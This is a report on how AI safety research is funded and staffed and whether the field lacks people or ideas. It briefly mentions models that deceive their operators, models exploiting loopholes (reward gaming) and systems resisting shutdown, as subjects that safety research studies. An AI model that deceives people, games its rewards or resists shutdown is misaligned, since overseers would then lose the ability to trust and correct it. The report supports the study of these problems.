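# Is AI safety research limited by capacity, and when should a researcher take on work nobody is doing?

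## How AI safety work is chosen and why some of it is left undone

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model will deceive the people who run it. The rest concerns governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that shape how companies build and use these systems. Companies, nonprofits, universities and governments all do some of this research, but none of them has the authority to assign work across the field. So a project can be left undone even when nearly everyone who considers it thinks it is a good one.

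In February 2025, Miles Brundage published *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*, which listed five topics he would leave to others. He had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the previous October after more than six years as a policy researcher and adviser, and was deciding what to do next.

The first was getting people to "feel the AGI", or grasp intuitively how soon artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) may arrive. He suggested demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, better charts, documentaries, and science fiction made with expert advice. The second was rules and infrastructure for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. His examples were credentials that let people prove they are human without giving up their privacy, and law that settles who is liable when an agent causes a major accident.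 He also wanted more forecasting of where AI will destroy jobs first, with particular concern for call centres in developing countries, and more thought about what people would do if paid work largely ended. He wanted more people to look for a bargain between the United States and the European Union that would keep the EU's AI Act from being severely weakened without driving AI companies out of Europe. Finally, he wanted better AI literacy, since even very educated people routinely believe chatbots' false statements.

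Brundage's brief explanation for leaving all five topics was that his skills and knowledge suited other problems better. He did not say that the topics mattered less, and he wrote of the first that public appreciation of the situation might turn out to be the biggest bottleneck of all. He had earlier considered working on some of them. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he listed the economic effects of AI among six research interests, said he hoped to communicate the pace of AI progress better, and mentioned the early implementation of the EU AI Act as a likely focus. He expected to narrow down to one or two subjects after a few months of exploring, and the February list shows some of what he dropped.

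Brundage chose to work on auditing. He spent the spring of 2025 writing about private governance, the theft of AI models and the safety practices of whole companies. By June, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, he had reduced the problem of governing the most advanced AI to three needs: standards, incentives for developers to follow them, and evidence that developers do. This work led him to cofound the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank, that year. He wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that its purpose is to make outside auditing of frontier AI companies effective and universal. AVERI plans to run some pilots but does not intend to become an audit firm. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would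 cover 14 staff for two years.

It is hard to say whether this was the right choice. Brundage did not estimate how valuable his work on any of the five topics would have been, and perhaps nobody could. He offered to advise occasionally and asked readers whether one of the topics might suit them, but the field has no office to which he could have sent the list.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

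Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, defines its subject as technical work to prevent future AI systems "from having large unintended negative effects on the world". This includes limiting what systems can do, making them follow instructions, giving them good values, controlling them even if their values are bad, and finding out how dangerous they are. The survey leaves out policy, misuse and standards, so most of Brundage's list falls outside it. A wider definition of "AI safety research" that includes governance fits this report's question better, because one person can often choose between technical and governance work.

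Teams inside AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do a large part of the technical research. Their great advantage is access, since the companies keep their best models closed to outsiders and own the computers that train them. However, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that some company employees say they have little more access than academics do.

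Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR (which tests what advanced models can do) try to move as fast as companies without the commercial pressure. They depend on donations, usually from several sources. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, with at least three philanthropic funders among its main supporters.

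Universities offer more freedom but much less money. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Transformer also reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Public money does reach related subjects. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes five new projects at a four-university American consortium funded by a $20 million federal award. One studies why people react differently to the same AI failure, and another is developing a public health course.

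Governments also run institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute funds research as well, and has announced 60 grants under its Alignment Project, with total support of £27 million. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the project's partners, so even this public programme depends partly on the industry. The last group is independent researchers, who have no employer, often live on small grants and tend to publish on web forums such as LessWrong.

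Outside the AI companies, most of the money for work on catastrophic risks comes from a few philanthropic funders. According to a table kept by Manifund, which also makes grants, Coefficient Giving (known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million in 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $35 million and Macroscopic $30 million. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing that year and expects to give $250 million in 2026.

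One organisation's view of what matters strongly influences which AI safety work gets funded. Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the money from the nine largest funders in the table in 2025, and its share would fall to a little over half in 2026 if the forecasts hold. These shares are rough because some funders pass money to others, and the table then counts it twice. The forecasts also change. An earlier edition, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, forecast $350 million from Longview in 2026, while the later one forecasts $200 million.

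### Where priorities come from

Inside a company, management sets the priorities for safety work. *Building technology to drive AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that commercial pressure and the race between companies ultimately dictate those priorities. "Ultimately" may be too strong, but some testimony supports a milder version of the claim. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large number of policy, communications and legal staff comb through papers before publication, and that people who expect a refusal stop proposing the project. He is a single anonymous source, but Brundage, who wrote under his own name and was on good terms with the company, gave a compatible account. He thought some constraints on publishing were reasonable, but they had become too much for him.

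Funders influence which research gets done by publishing calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) listed 21 areas of technical research that the funder wanted to support. It starred the funder's favourites, put a dagger beside topics that would face a high bar, and advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid the daggers. Other calls are narrower. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, and includes a section on what the foundation will not fund. Companies also publish calls for outside researchers. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download. It lists some directions the company finds promising and notes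 that the list is deliberately incomplete.

TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) describes a March 2026 seminar at Ohio State University where the official in charge of foundation relations took faculty through the current funding calls from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. A professor who writes a proposal after such a seminar has probably started from the funder's topics.

Mentors matter most for newcomers, who usually start on a problem that a more senior person can supervise. The influence also runs the other way. Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a neural network, and their "mechanistic" branch, which aims to reverse-engineer the network's internal steps, became very popular with students. The demand for advisers then drew some established language researchers into it, as Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe observed in a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes: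 "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the whole surge misguided and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of associated grantmakers. He has his own research agenda to defend, of course. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which makes its criticism of the field's funders more credible if anything.)

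Personal judgement also shapes what people work on, as it did for Brundage. A more recent case is Sampura Research, a nonprofit that two former Google employees are building. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes their plan for a "judge" that combines human reviewers with AI to catch models exploiting loopholes, a job for which companies increasingly use AI alone. The founders picked the task because they think people still have something to add. People can do little with such judgement without a salary or a grant, and the founders also had to persuade donors, who have given $6.5 million and pledged another $4.2 million.

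Managers direct only their own teams, funders direct only their own money, and they disagree with each other. NDTV Profit describes the field as a coalition of camps whose priorities sometimes clash, with some worried about systems that resist shutdown and others convinced that such talk distracts from harms to workers today.

A task can stay undone even if nobody thinks it is worthless. In his remarks on AI literacy, Brundage said that, as far as he knew, no company had published evidence that its interface design helps users trust a chatbot the right amount. A company could run that study but might not like the result. A grantmaker with a list of alignment topics may not have thought of it. A student would need an adviser who cares about interfaces, and Brundage himself was busy with auditing. It is also possible that several of them considered the study and found a good reason not to do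 it. An outsider who sees only that the study is missing can't tell which of these happened.

A few people do look for such gaps. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists a programme at the company AE Studio that searches for good but overlooked ideas in alignment. The entry also shows how little attention such work can get. A comment beneath the review, apparently from AE Studio, pointed out that the papers and posts listed as the programme's outputs did not exist.

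### The terms, and the two questions

A researcher's *top priority* is the problem she considers most important for the field as a whole. If she believes that deceptive models are the greatest danger, her top priority is detecting deception, even if her job is to write about export controls.

An *unassigned task* is one that looks good and that no person or organisation has taken on. The interface study was unassigned in early 2025 if Brundage knew of all the work at the companies and no outsider had started on it. None of his five topics was unassigned as a whole. For example, other researchers had already published on infrastructure for agents, and OpenAI had an economic research team. Brundage was asking for more people to work on the topics, not claiming that nobody did.

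*Marginal value is the value added by one more unit of an input, such as one researcher-year.* The Arb Research survey lists 44 outputs from 2025 on sparse coding, a way of splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. A forty-fifth might add little, even if the first 44 were very useful together.

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best thing a researcher gives up by choosing something else. Brundage used the term when he left OpenAI, explaining that while he stayed he had no time for some research he thought important.

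*Replaceability* is the likelihood that someone else would do the same work if this researcher did not. When Brundage resigned, OpenAI arranged to move the economic research team, until recently part of his group, under its new chief economist. That work was therefore highly replaceable, at least in his case.

The first question is whether AI safety research is limited by capacity or by ideas. *Capacity* here means the working time of people able to do, supervise or fund safety research. The field is capacity-limited if more capacity would add more output than more good research ideas would, and idea-limited if the opposite is true. The second question is whether a researcher who notices an unassigned task should leave her top priority to do it.

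To decide whether to take on a task nobody is doing, a researcher needs some view of whether the field lacks capacity. If it does, the task is most likely undone because everyone competent is busy, so its neglect is little evidence against its value. If she passes it by, probably nobody else will pick it up soon. But the same shortage means that nobody is free to take over her current work, so she would also give up a lot by switching.

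Suppose that good ideas are scarce and capable people are looking for projects. If a task looks attractive but has been left undone for years, a researcher has reason to doubt it, because someone with free time should have found it. If the task is good, she may only be starting it a little before someone else would. Less is also lost if she leaves her current work, since others could take it over. Whether the field is limited by capacity therefore affects the value of both the neglected task and her current work, but it doesn't by itself settle whether she should switch. Her particular skills still matter, as they did for Brundage.

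The argument that connects the two questions is spread across philosophy, game theory, surveys of the field and many forum posts, and readers often have to reconstruct the links between its parts. One part complicates the case for filling a gap. Some tasks stay undone because other people considered them and foresaw harm, and the person who finally acts may simply be the most optimistic of the group, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

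## What it means to say that a field is limited by capacity

A field can have plenty of one kind of capacity and very little of another. People who call AI safety "talent-constrained" or "bottlenecked" may therefore be making different claims, and a researcher who doesn't know which kind of capacity they mean can draw the wrong conclusion about where to work.

### What can be in short supply

MATS, which runs a research fellowship for people entering AI safety, interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found many newcomers but few people who could supervise them. This is close to the opposite of a shortage of junior researchers, in which experienced people would have places on their projects and nobody good enough to fill them. A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, even when there is money to pay them all. Many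 organisations therefore hire only people who need very little supervision.

Money can also run short. *Constraints on effective altruism*, a wiki entry about the movement that supplies many of the field's donors, describes two imaginary organisations with ten staff each. Organisation A is short of talent, as it has $5 million a year but has spent a year failing to find anyone suitable. Organisation B has less than $1 million and is so short of money that it has had to turn away good applicants. Most real organisations fall somewhere between the two.

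A shortage of people who can judge proposals looks the same to a grant applicant as a shortage of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post that Coefficient Giving published in May 2026, says that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years. Most of that money depends on very few advisers who can find projects, check them, and recruit founders for new ones. Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* reports that good grants already go unmade for this reason, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend. These sources aren't independent, because Hazell has worked at Coefficient Giving, which is also the main funder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

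In response to the recruitment post, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could make good use of another $10 million. He asked why Coefficient Giving didn't simply fund them. The post's author replied that some grantees want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and that some would spend the extra money usefully but not usefully enough to meet its standard. Others had only recently become able to use more money, or were waiting for someone to have time to assess them. More grantmakers would help the organisations waiting to be assessed, but not projects that fall below the standard.

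Finally, good ideas may be scarce. The field then has enough money, supervisors and junior researchers, but nobody knows what research would help.

In this report, shortages of capacity include shortages of juniors, supervisors and grantmakers but not of money, although money can buy people's time. 80,000 Hours promoted the idea of "talent gaps" in 2015, but by 2018 it thought the phrase had caused enough confusion to need a correction. Its article *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* recommends naming the specific skill that is missing, and lists eight kinds of bottleneck, including political capital, coordination, management and "insights", meaning new ideas about how to solve the problem. *Eight Fundamental Constraints for Growing a Research Organization* (Wildeford, 2024) adds others, such as the time new staff take to become productive, however many the organisation can afford,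 and the need for existing staff to be comfortable with the growth.

### The strict sense and the loose sense

In the strict sense, a binding constraint is the input whose shortage fixes the output, so that adding other inputs changes nothing. Suppose that every project needs one mentor, four juniors and one idea, and that the field has 100 mentors, 1,000 juniors and 500 ideas. Writing M, J and I for the three numbers:

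projects = the smallest of M, J/4 and I

There are enough mentors for 100 projects, enough juniors for 250 and enough ideas for 500. The field therefore runs 100 projects and leaves 600 juniors and 400 ideas unused. One more mentor would add a project, but more juniors or ideas would not.

Once there are 250 mentors, they are no longer the only constraint. Another project would then take both one more mentor and four more juniors, because there are no juniors left for a new mentor to work with and nobody free to supervise new juniors. So a field can have two binding constraints at once. 80,000 Hours gives the plausible example of an organisation that has a simple plan it could easily expand, but that may be short of both money and people because it needs expensive staff with a rare skill.

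The loose sense is more common in conversation. Here the "constraint" is just the input with the highest marginal value, and the other inputs still help. With the same three numbers, suppose instead that

output = M^0.4 × J^0.3 × I^0.3

Economists call this the Cobb–Douglas form. Each exponent is roughly the percentage by which output grows when that input grows by 1%. Output is about 323 units, but the units are arbitrary, so this can't be compared with the 100 projects. The marginal value of an input is its exponent times total output, divided by the amount the field already has. For mentors that is 0.4 × 323 / 100, or about 1.29.

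| One more... | Fixed recipe: projects added | Formula: units of output added |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor | 1 | 1.29 |
| Junior | 0 | 0.10 |
| Idea | 0 | 0.19 |

One more mentor would raise output about as much as 13 more juniors or 7 more ideas. Doubling the number of juniors would still raise output by 23%, whereas under the fixed recipe it would not raise output at all.

Both examples use made-up figures, and a real field probably falls somewhere between them. The fixed recipe is too rigid, because a mentor can usually take on a fifth junior if she accepts slightly worse work. But the formula makes juniors too good a substitute for mentors. It implies that a field that lost half its mentors could restore its output by having two and a half times as many juniors, which is hard to reconcile with what MATS heard about supervision.

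A funder also has to weigh marginal value against cost. If training or recruiting a mentor costs more than 13 times as much as recruiting a junior, the money does more good spent on juniors, even under the formula.

### The dispute over the word

In a forum discussion about careers in AI safety, one commenter objected to the loose use of "constraint". The slowest machine on a factory floor sets the pace, but in AI safety, the commenter argued, more money gets more work done and so do more people, so anyone who says the field is "definitely" constrained by one of them must mean only that it has the higher marginal value, and should offer evidence. The commenter also expected the marginal values to be close together, since intelligent funders are already moving money towards whatever is scarcest.

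Another participant replied that the two cases differ only in degree. In mathematics, the shadow price of a constraint is the extra output from loosening it by one unit. In a factory, this price is zero for every machine except the slowest. In a messier system, several constraints have prices above zero, and all of them are real constraints. The two columns of the table are shadow prices, so they put the strict and loose senses on one scale. The strict sense is the extreme case in which only one price is positive (or, with two binding constraints, in which neither input helps without the other).

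The reply is right about the mathematics, and economists who study poor countries already treat "binding" as a matter of degree. Their "most binding constraint" is the obstacle whose removal would add most to growth, as Santos and Hani explain in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. Rodrik, in *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, starts from the idea that "not all constraints bind equally". But someone who uses the loose sense still needs evidence that easing one constraint would help much more than easing any of the others.

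Funders will not necessarily even out the marginal values of different inputs. A sensible funder tries to equalise the value of the last dollar spent on each input, so one mentor can still be worth 13 juniors if a mentor costs 13 times as much. Funding also takes time to increase the supply of skilled people. 80,000 Hours noted in 2018 that large funders had been entering its priority areas since 2014, and that the supply of people with the right skills had still not caught up. Raising pay may be an expensive solution. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises everyone's salary by 10% to attract an eleventh, its wage bill rises from 10 old salaries to 12.1, so the new person costs 2.1 times the old salary.

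Some writers also use the strict phrase when they seem to mean something milder. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, announced a residency in spring 2026 for generalists such as programme managers, founders and chiefs of staff. They called this kind of talent "the binding constraint", but they also wrote of getting "smaller returns" from additional researchers, which implies that another researcher still adds something. They declined to claim that generalists have more impact than researchers, and rested much of their case on how hard generalists are to find. But a job can be hard to fill because it needs an unusual mix of skills, and filling it might still add less than hiring another researcher.

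Todd (2022), in *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, prefers to replace the yes-or-no language with a "bar", the cost-effectiveness of the last project worth funding or the last job worth doing. More money always helps a little, but its value falls as the best opportunities get funded. He also thinks a twofold change in the bar rarely matters to a decision, given how uncertain everything else is, while a fivefold or tenfold change might. The same rule of thumb seems sensible for people, so if mentors were worth only twice as much as juniors, hardly anyone should change career because of it.

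### Limited for whom?

Under the fixed recipe, the field is capacity-limited if "capacity" means mentors but not if it means juniors, because one more junior adds nothing. Under the formula, one more mentor adds more than one more idea, but one more idea adds about as much as two juniors. The same field is therefore capacity-limited if the next person to join is a mentor and idea-limited if that person is a junior.

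This matters to a researcher thinking of leaving her top priority for an unassigned task, because opportunity costs can differ greatly within a field that "lacks capacity". Under the fixed recipe, the field loses a whole project when a mentor leaves, but loses nothing when one of the 600 unused juniors leaves, as long as she can do the new task without a mentor.

What limits a field also depends on the time span considered. Forum participants who agree that the field needs more top researchers disagree about why it has so few. Some blame a lack of money, because it can take five years or more of paid work to find out who the best people are, and few funders will pay for that long. On this view, today's shortage of senior people is partly the result of an earlier shortage of money. 80,000 Hours says that organisations tend to report what they will lack over the next year, while someone building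 up skills needs to know what the field will lack over the next five to twenty years.

### What evidence would separate capacity from ideas

If supervisors are the limit, they are fully booked while able junior researchers look for places and good ideas go unpursued. If ideas are the limit, supervisors and juniors have time to spare, and someone quickly takes up a promising new idea. Newcomers may also crowd onto the same few topics, though their supervisors' interests can cause that too. If grantmakers are the limit, money goes unspent while strong proposals go unread.

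Simple counts can mislead. Kairos and Constellation report that hundreds of people may apply for a non-research job that only a handful could do. Ideas are even harder to count. Wildeford says that people almost never name a lack of important work as what holds their organisation back. A reader suggested that this is because researchers easily think of exciting projects but can rarely tell which ones would make a difference. Wildeford agreed, and added that an organisation with a bad strategy often doesn't know it. So a field can have a long list of undone projects and still be severely short of good ones.

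Ratios have a similar problem. A commenter on the grantmaking post estimated that the field has about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, and doubted that this was too many to handle. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the workforce estimate seemed too low, and that the relevant number is how many people *could* be working on AI safety if someone funded them. That number would be more useful in principle, but nobody knows it, and the commenter was not convinced.

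A stronger test is to add more of one input and watch the output. Developing countries ran something like this test with schooling. According to Santos and Hani, average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, but on average this did not raise income per person. In Ghana, schooling expanded greatly while income stagnated. One explanation is that a lack of skills was not holding these economies back. Another is that the schools taught so little that the supply of skills barely grew. If AI safety fellowships produced many more graduates and research hardly improved, the same two explanations would be possible. To tell them apart, someone would have to check whether the graduates could do the work.

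Santos and Hani also separate three reasons why firms may lack the workers they need: too few people have the skills, the people who have them are in the wrong places, or hiring them is too costly or risky. AI safety may have some of each. MATS found that some large organisations had room for more researchers but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount rules, and training more people would not fix that.

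The equivalent test for ideas is to publish several good ones with funding attached. If competent people start on them within a few months and do useful work, the field was probably short of ideas. If they say they would like to but have no time, it was short of capacity. The test works only if several good judges have already endorsed the ideas, since an idea might otherwise go unused because it is bad.

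## The evidence that researchers are scarcer than ideas

The argument that AI safety lacks researchers more than ideas is roughly that the field has more worthwhile projects than people to do them, and that the projects are specified well enough for someone to start, so more people would mean more good work. No single source makes the argument in this form, but people in the field have published evidence for each part of it. The last step is the weakest, because new people also need supervision and funding.

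### Lists of undone projects

In 2023, Lawrence Chan published a list of nine projects he would consider if he were not working on safety standards for AI companies at ARC Evals (now METR). One was interpretability research that aims to explain most of what the best models do. Two others were turning other people's half-finished results into proper papers and writing blog posts on subjects that confuse researchers. A fourth was drawing up concrete projects for subfields that had none. The other five would bring in money or people: helping Open Philanthropy give money away faster, finding other funders, running the Long-Term Future Fund (which makes small grants, often to individuals), recruiting senior researchers, and helping junior ones get from training programmes into jobs.

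So more than half of the list was about relieving shortages of money and people, which shows what an experienced researcher thought the problems were. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer could have started on one of the projects. Chan wrote the list in about eight hours and expected to be wrong about many of the facts. He wasn't sure that his kind of interpretability was possible. If he returned to technical research, he would first spend at least two weeks working out what to do. He also thought newcomers should complete something like a conference paper and a review of the area before writing research agendas.

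Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation looking for new projects to launch, published a longer list the same year. It collected about 300 ideas, most of them from outsiders. Three researchers scored each idea in about two minutes, then spent half an hour on each of the best 30. The final list has 20 projects, five of which concern pandemics. The team estimated that it would drop about 40% of the projects after another five to ten hours of study on each, roughly the same rate as in its previous round. That would leave about 12 of the 20. A reader asked whether the team knew why nobody had done these projects already. One of the researchers replied that they had a rough sense of the reasons but had not considered the question explicitly.

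Some of the listed work has since been done, though there is little sign that the lists caused it. Coordination between AI companies was one of Rethink's five favourite projects. Soon afterwards the companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a comment that seems to come from Rethink's team conceded that the project had become less neglected and probably harder for outsiders. Chan had complained that nobody had listed concrete projects on deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was offering money for experiments on deceptive alignment. Training programmes for junior researchers have also multiplied.

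Other gaps are still open. Rethink wanted someone to steer top security experts towards AI companies. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' board required security skills. The review found very few programmes that teach those skills to people entering the field. Senior researchers also remain scarce, and one funder still supplies most of the philanthropic money. Most of these gaps call for experienced people, and training beginners does little to supply them quickly.

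Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered funding for work in 21 areas. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. The funder described the call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was for such funding.

A companion guide from Open Philanthropy describes each area in detail, and the call points applicants to it for suggested projects. A researcher could start work from this much more easily than from Chan's or Rethink's lists. But applicants still had to supply the research plan, and the funder warned that the areas reflected what its evaluators happened to know. It also set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, though it doubted that any existing technique would work there. The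 funder was therefore mainly seeking people for established lines of work. The call is good evidence that those lines could use more people, but it does little to show that anyone knows how to align superintelligence.

The most direct support for the first premise comes from the same funder a year later, by then renamed Coefficient Giving. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the funder's staff saw dozens of new projects that somebody ought to start, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors, but many important gaps had drawn no good applications. In these cases the funder had the money and the idea but nobody to run the project. The post was a job advertisement, so it deserves somewhat less weight, and people who could have run these projects may have thought them less valuable than the funder did.

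### Policy proposals without advocates

A similar complaint in AI policy is that researchers publish good proposals and move on, leaving them "orphaned" because nobody drafts the bill or takes it to a legislator. An American advocate who makes this argument counted fewer than 60 full-time advocates for AI governance in the United States, about one for every three researchers, and listed eleven orphaned proposals. One, from 2020, was that AI companies promise in advance to share most of the profits from transformative AI with the rest of humanity. Another, from 2021, was that the US government promise in a letter not to prosecute companies under antitrust law for agreeing on minimum safety standards. As far as the advocate knew in 2025, nobody had drafted the letter or written a sample profit-sharing clause for a company's charter.

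A competent lawyer could probably draft either in a few weeks. Other proposals on the list are much less ready. Several people want to make AI developers carry insurance, but the advocate's own organisation never settled how much cover the law should require. Proposals to track advanced chips lacked estimates of what the necessary hardware would cost and how long it would take to develop. These proposals need more research before anyone could advocate a definite version of them. So the list is better evidence that there is plenty to do than that the work is ready to start. The advocate also had a stake in the matter, having run a group that competed with researchers for donors' money.

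A commenter objected that there should be far more proposals than drafts. Policies vary enormously in value, and some that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful, so it makes sense to discard many at each stage. This is a good reason not to draft everything, but drafting is also one way to discover that a proposal is impractical. The advocate's group had to decide which department would house a new AI safety office, and in the process learned that the government's standards agency had no interest in enforcing safety rules, which they probably would not have learned from the academic literature.

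*The current bottleneck is political will not research* argues that even the best plan researchers can produce depends on political support that is still far off, and that the beliefs of between 100 and 1,000 people will decide whether that support comes. If that is right, the field is still short of people, but it needs people who can persuade senior officials, and another researcher or drafter would not help much.

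### How the reported shortage has changed since 2023

For several years before 2023, grantmakers mostly told people that they had more money than good projects. In July 2023, John Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that this had reversed within a month or two. Wentworth, an independent researcher living on a grant, relied mostly on word of mouth. He had heard that a recent grant round drew far more promising applications than it could pay for, and that the Long-Term Future Fund was running short of money. A commenter blamed FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, because its money and the promise of more had drawn many people into the field who stayed after the money was gone.

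Other commenters had instead heard from Open Philanthropy's staff that they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand money out fast enough. Figures one commenter compiled for 2022 help reconcile the two accounts. Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. An established organisation could therefore find plenty of money while an individual who wanted $40,000 could not. Chan's list also reported that a single person was evaluating all of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, which supports this reading. One participant still thought Open Philanthropy was short of money as well, because it had publicly raised its standards after FTX collapsed.

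Two months after Wentworth, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the field had far more able people than places to put them. He had just founded Apollo Research and said that this made him biased. He thought the applicants to Apollo's first hiring round alone could have staffed a handful of new organisations. He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 suitable people for every job. The low end includes only people who could contribute within a month of starting work, while the high end includes those who could do so within six months with decent mentorship. Most of this larger surplus therefore depended on mentors the field did not have.

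Hobbhahn answered that every mentor was once a junior, and he thought many fairly junior people would do the job well if somebody let them try. The best existing mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had good pay, good colleagues and little reason to take on newcomers. New organisations would give other people somewhere to learn to lead. Some people said the field needed better research agendas first. He replied that a new group could spend its first year replicating or extending other people's work, and that its own ideas would come later.

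He suggested that funders give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, or at most $1.5 million per group. He argued that little would be lost if more than half of the new organisations failed, because most of their staff would otherwise not be working on safety. That is plausible for juniors with no other way into the field, but much less so for the group's leader, who may well be able to supervise research elsewhere.

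The field has since gained far more money and trainees. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, and reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If all of them accepted 3%, those places would imply roughly 67,000 to 83,000 applications, though from far fewer people, since many apply to several programmes. Another 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for policy work and produce, by the paper's best guess, some hundreds of graduates a year.

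These figures need some care because the acceptance rates come from the author's unpublished research. The author reported having only four months in the field, but several more experienced people gave feedback on the draft. The review also relies heavily on MATS and on Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, because they publish far more about hiring than anyone else, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. The review found almost no recent public information on what policy organisations need.

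Even the size of the field is uncertain. Hobbhahn assumed that 100 to 500 people were working full-time on alignment in 2023, and wanted the number to grow tenfold every two years, which would have meant 1,000 to 5,000 by September 2025. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* put AI safety as a whole at about 1,400 full-time workers in May 2026, assuming that the growth between Stephen McAleese's counts for 2022 and 2025 had continued. A grantmaker thought this too low, saying that the 2025 count had left out academics who do relevant work and some staff at AI companies, but had no better number.

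MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. As a crude comparison, if 2,000 fellows joined the field at that rate, it would gain 1,600 people in one year, more than the commenter's estimate of 1,400 for the entire field. So the field must be much larger than 1,400, or most programmes must place far fewer of their graduates than MATS does, or the same people must be counted several times as they pass through different programmes. All three are probably true to some extent. These numbers make it hard to conclude that the field's main problem is a lack of people who want to join.

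### Rejected applicants and empty senior posts

Fellowships turn away nearly everyone who applies, while employers complain that they can't find people. The 23 interviews that MATS Research conducted in late 2025 suggest that this happens because most of the rejected applicants aren't the kind of people the field is short of. Many applicants instead conclude that the shortage isn't real.

Suppose an organisation has one senior researcher with time to supervise two juniors, and 50 able juniors apply. It hires two, rejects 48, and keeps advertising for a second senior researcher. The 48 come away from this hiring round believing that the field doesn't need them, while the organisation tells everyone it is desperate for talent.

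Employers are also cautious about hiring because a mistake uses up scarce supervision time. According to MATS Research, they put the most trust in having worked with a candidate themselves, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague who has. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Some employers would like four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Such trials might find more people who need little supervision, but they would not add supervisors for everyone else.

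Some of the rejections are probably mistakes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a programme with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and that even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well. Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for. So the field may have rejected a few of the people it most needs, and a rejection is weaker evidence about an applicant's ability than it seems.

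The interviews have limits. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and one person, John Teichman, conducted every interview and wrote up his impressions. He did not report how many of the 23 held each view, and he spoke to relatively few people in governance. When a reader asked how accurate an earlier MATS report, from 2024, had proved, Teichman said he had not checked formally but thought it was roughly right. MATS also depends on donations to train people, which could bias its conclusions, but it gains nothing obvious by reporting that the field can't absorb the junior researchers it already has.

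Technical employers preferred people who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda to people who would set a new one. This supports the original argument more directly, because we would expect that preference if organisations had more ideas for experiments than people to run them. However, the interviewees also expected AI to take over much of this work within a few years.

People who recruit for the field say that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a post in operations or programme management often attracts no more than five. In 2023 Hobbhahn had stopped worrying about hiring operations staff, because he found that plenty of good ones wanted to enter the field. By 2026 operations jobs were among the hardest to fill, especially at senior levels. An organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to take on more researchers, however many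 apply.

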